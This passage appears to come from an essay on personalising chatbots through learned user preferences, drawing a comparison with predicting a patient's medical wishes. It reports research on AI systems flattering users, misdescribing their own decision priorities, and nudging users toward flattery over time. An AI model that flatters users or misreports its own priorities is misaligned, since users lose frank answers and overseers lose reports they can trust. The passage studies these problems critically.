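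The poor result for prompts is weak evidence against using them. The chatbots were small by current standards, and the ones with personal prompts gave shorter answers, which participants tended to rate lower. Adjusting for length removed much of the disadvantage.

The study also tested how well a language model, GPT-4o, could predict each participant's ranking of the four chatbots from their demographic details, their own account of their values, and their conversations. Its overall ranking was close to the participants', although it swapped the two fine-tuned chatbots. But it picked an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so more accurate predictions were possible.

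The accuracy argument for combining personal and pooled evidence is the same for AI systems as in medicine. Personal evidence may add little in ordinary conversation, but it would matter much more on questions where people firmly disagree. Results for chatbots can't show how much people differ about tube feeding.

### Asking why

A record of choices doesn't show why a user preferred a short answer to a long one, just as a patient's refusal doesn't show why she refused. If the user found the long answer too long to read on her phone, she may want it when she is at her desk, but a reward model that has learned only that she picks short answers will keep favouring them. Asking her why once could be more useful than collecting several more comparisons.

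*FaST* (2025) takes a step in this direction by using a short questionnaire to learn how much a user cares about each of several features of an answer. P-GenRM goes further and writes out a rationale for the user's preference.

A written rationale is useful only if it matches what the system does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared language models' stated priorities with their decisions in simplified medical cases, where a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers used a choice model to estimate how heavily each language model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm, and also asked the language model to state those weights. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the estimated weights matched 82% of its decisions and the stated weights only 24%. With more reasoning, the figures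 were 75% and 58%. The study tested the models' own priorities rather than a user's, but a system that misdescribes its own priorities could easily misdescribe how it applies a user's.

### A profile the user can correct

Users can also check what a system has inferred about them, which S cannot do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a practical reason to involve them. Reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings, and even trained raters agreed only moderately with each other. The paper concludes that the user concerned would be the best judge.

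People also seem to prefer being asked about their preferences to having them inferred. In PRISM-X, methods that learn from explicit judgments and stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100 in participants' acceptability ratings. Methods that infer preferences from things like chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53.

Showing users a profile they can understand is harder. In Eldagla and colleagues' method, developers could mix and rescale the dimensions in many ways without changing any predictions, so telling a user that she scores 0.7 on the third dimension would mean nothing. Adding labels may not help. The researchers had two language models write sample texts to define concepts such as repetition and fluency. For repetition, the two sets of samples produced directions that partly opposed each other. A profile could therefore show that a user likes or dislikes repetition,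 depending on which model wrote the samples. A profile based on separate features, like those in FaST, would be easier to read.

Correcting the profile also has to change the system's behaviour. When Yamin and colleagues told models which priorities to use, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with more reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. If a user deletes "prefers brief answers" from her profile, the developers should check that the system stops favouring brief answers.

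The profile should also show which entries come from the user's own choices and which from people like her. Otherwise she might accept a guess based on her group because she assumes it reflects something she once said. The profile should show how uncertain each entry is, too. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving each weight as a single number, which looks the same whether it is based on four comparisons or four hundred.

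### Learning to flatter

People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so a system that learns from approval can easily learn sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. Suppose a man asks whether his chest pain can wait until Monday, and rates answers higher when they say it can. A personal reward model would learn to reassure him. A pooled model might be safer here, since most of its raters don't have chest pain and can judge the answers more calmly.

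Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score their chatbots' answers for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned chatbots scored half a point higher than the others. With length and other traits held fixed, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, so the added sycophancy would account for about 1.1 points. The fine-tuned chatbots also gave more specific answers, which would account for about 2.2 points. Sycophancy was therefore probably not the main reason people liked these chatbots, but fine-tuning still increased it.

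This comparison groups the two fine-tuned chatbots together, so it doesn't show that personalised training causes more flattery than pooled training. Personalisation is dangerous because a system could learn which falsehoods a user likes to hear.

Flattery also built up within conversations. A more sycophantic message from either the chatbot or the user tended to lead to a slightly more sycophantic reply from the other. When GPT-4o played the users, the chatbots instead became less sycophantic after a flattering message, so developers who test only with simulated users could miss the problem. The study did not follow people long enough to show whether flattery harmed them.

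### What should stay the same for everyone

A chatbot should let a user's preferences change the length, tone and level of detail of its answers. Those preferences shouldn't change its answer about whether two drugs are safe together, because drug safety doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. They also shouldn't affect whether the chatbot helps someone hurt another person.

If users controlled every weight, someone who wanted harmful answers could choose something close to a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer, comparisons in which they had chosen the more harmless one, or both. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared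 with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both.

Estimating a range of scores for each answer offers some protection. Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the same caution could be a bad policy for religion or politics, where it might rule out any answer that a minority strongly dislikes.

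Someone has to decide which questions have the same answer for everyone and which are up to the user. Comparisons can't settle this because they show what people prefer, not which preferences should count. Developers could at least publish the limits they set and their reasons, so that users and outsiders can dispute them.

### How the clinic differs

Unlike S, most chatbot users can answer questions, so developers have much less excuse for guessing what users want. If it's unclear whether a user wants A or B, the chatbot can ask or offer both. A wrong guess usually does little harm, and the user can correct it.

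But people can object only to what they notice. A low-income student who never reads about Pell Grants won't know that the chatbot has omitted the grants. Many users will also never open their profile, and their behaviour is a poor substitute for their stated preferences. In PRISM-X, participants' stated favourites matched behavioural signals, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time.

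Another difference is who bears the consequences. Tube feeding affects S far more than anyone else, although it matters a great deal to her family. A chatbot may help a landlord write an eviction notice or a campaigner persuade thousands of voters. Even an accurate prediction of what these users want can't show whether the answer is fair to the tenant or the voters. Pooling people's ratings doesn't solve this either, because the raters are often not the people affected.

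A chatbot can also change the preferences it learns from. No PPP can alter what S wanted before her collapse, but a chatbot may talk to the same person every day. Suppose a user prefers flattering answers to frank ones 60% of the time. The chatbot predicts that he will want flattery and gives him little else, and after a year he prefers it 80% of the time. The chatbot's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80% only because he has changed, but a developer who judged the system by its accuracy would count this as an improvement. The ACPAgent study had a similar problem on a small scale, since some participants changed their answers after reading the program's reasoning.

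One safeguard is to record what users want from a chatbot before they start using it. These statements may stay fairly accurate over time. When PRISM-X participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made some edits. If a user's later choices differ from his statement, the chatbot may have influenced him, or he may have changed his mind for good reasons. The chatbot could show him the statement and some of his recent choices, and ask which he wants it to follow.
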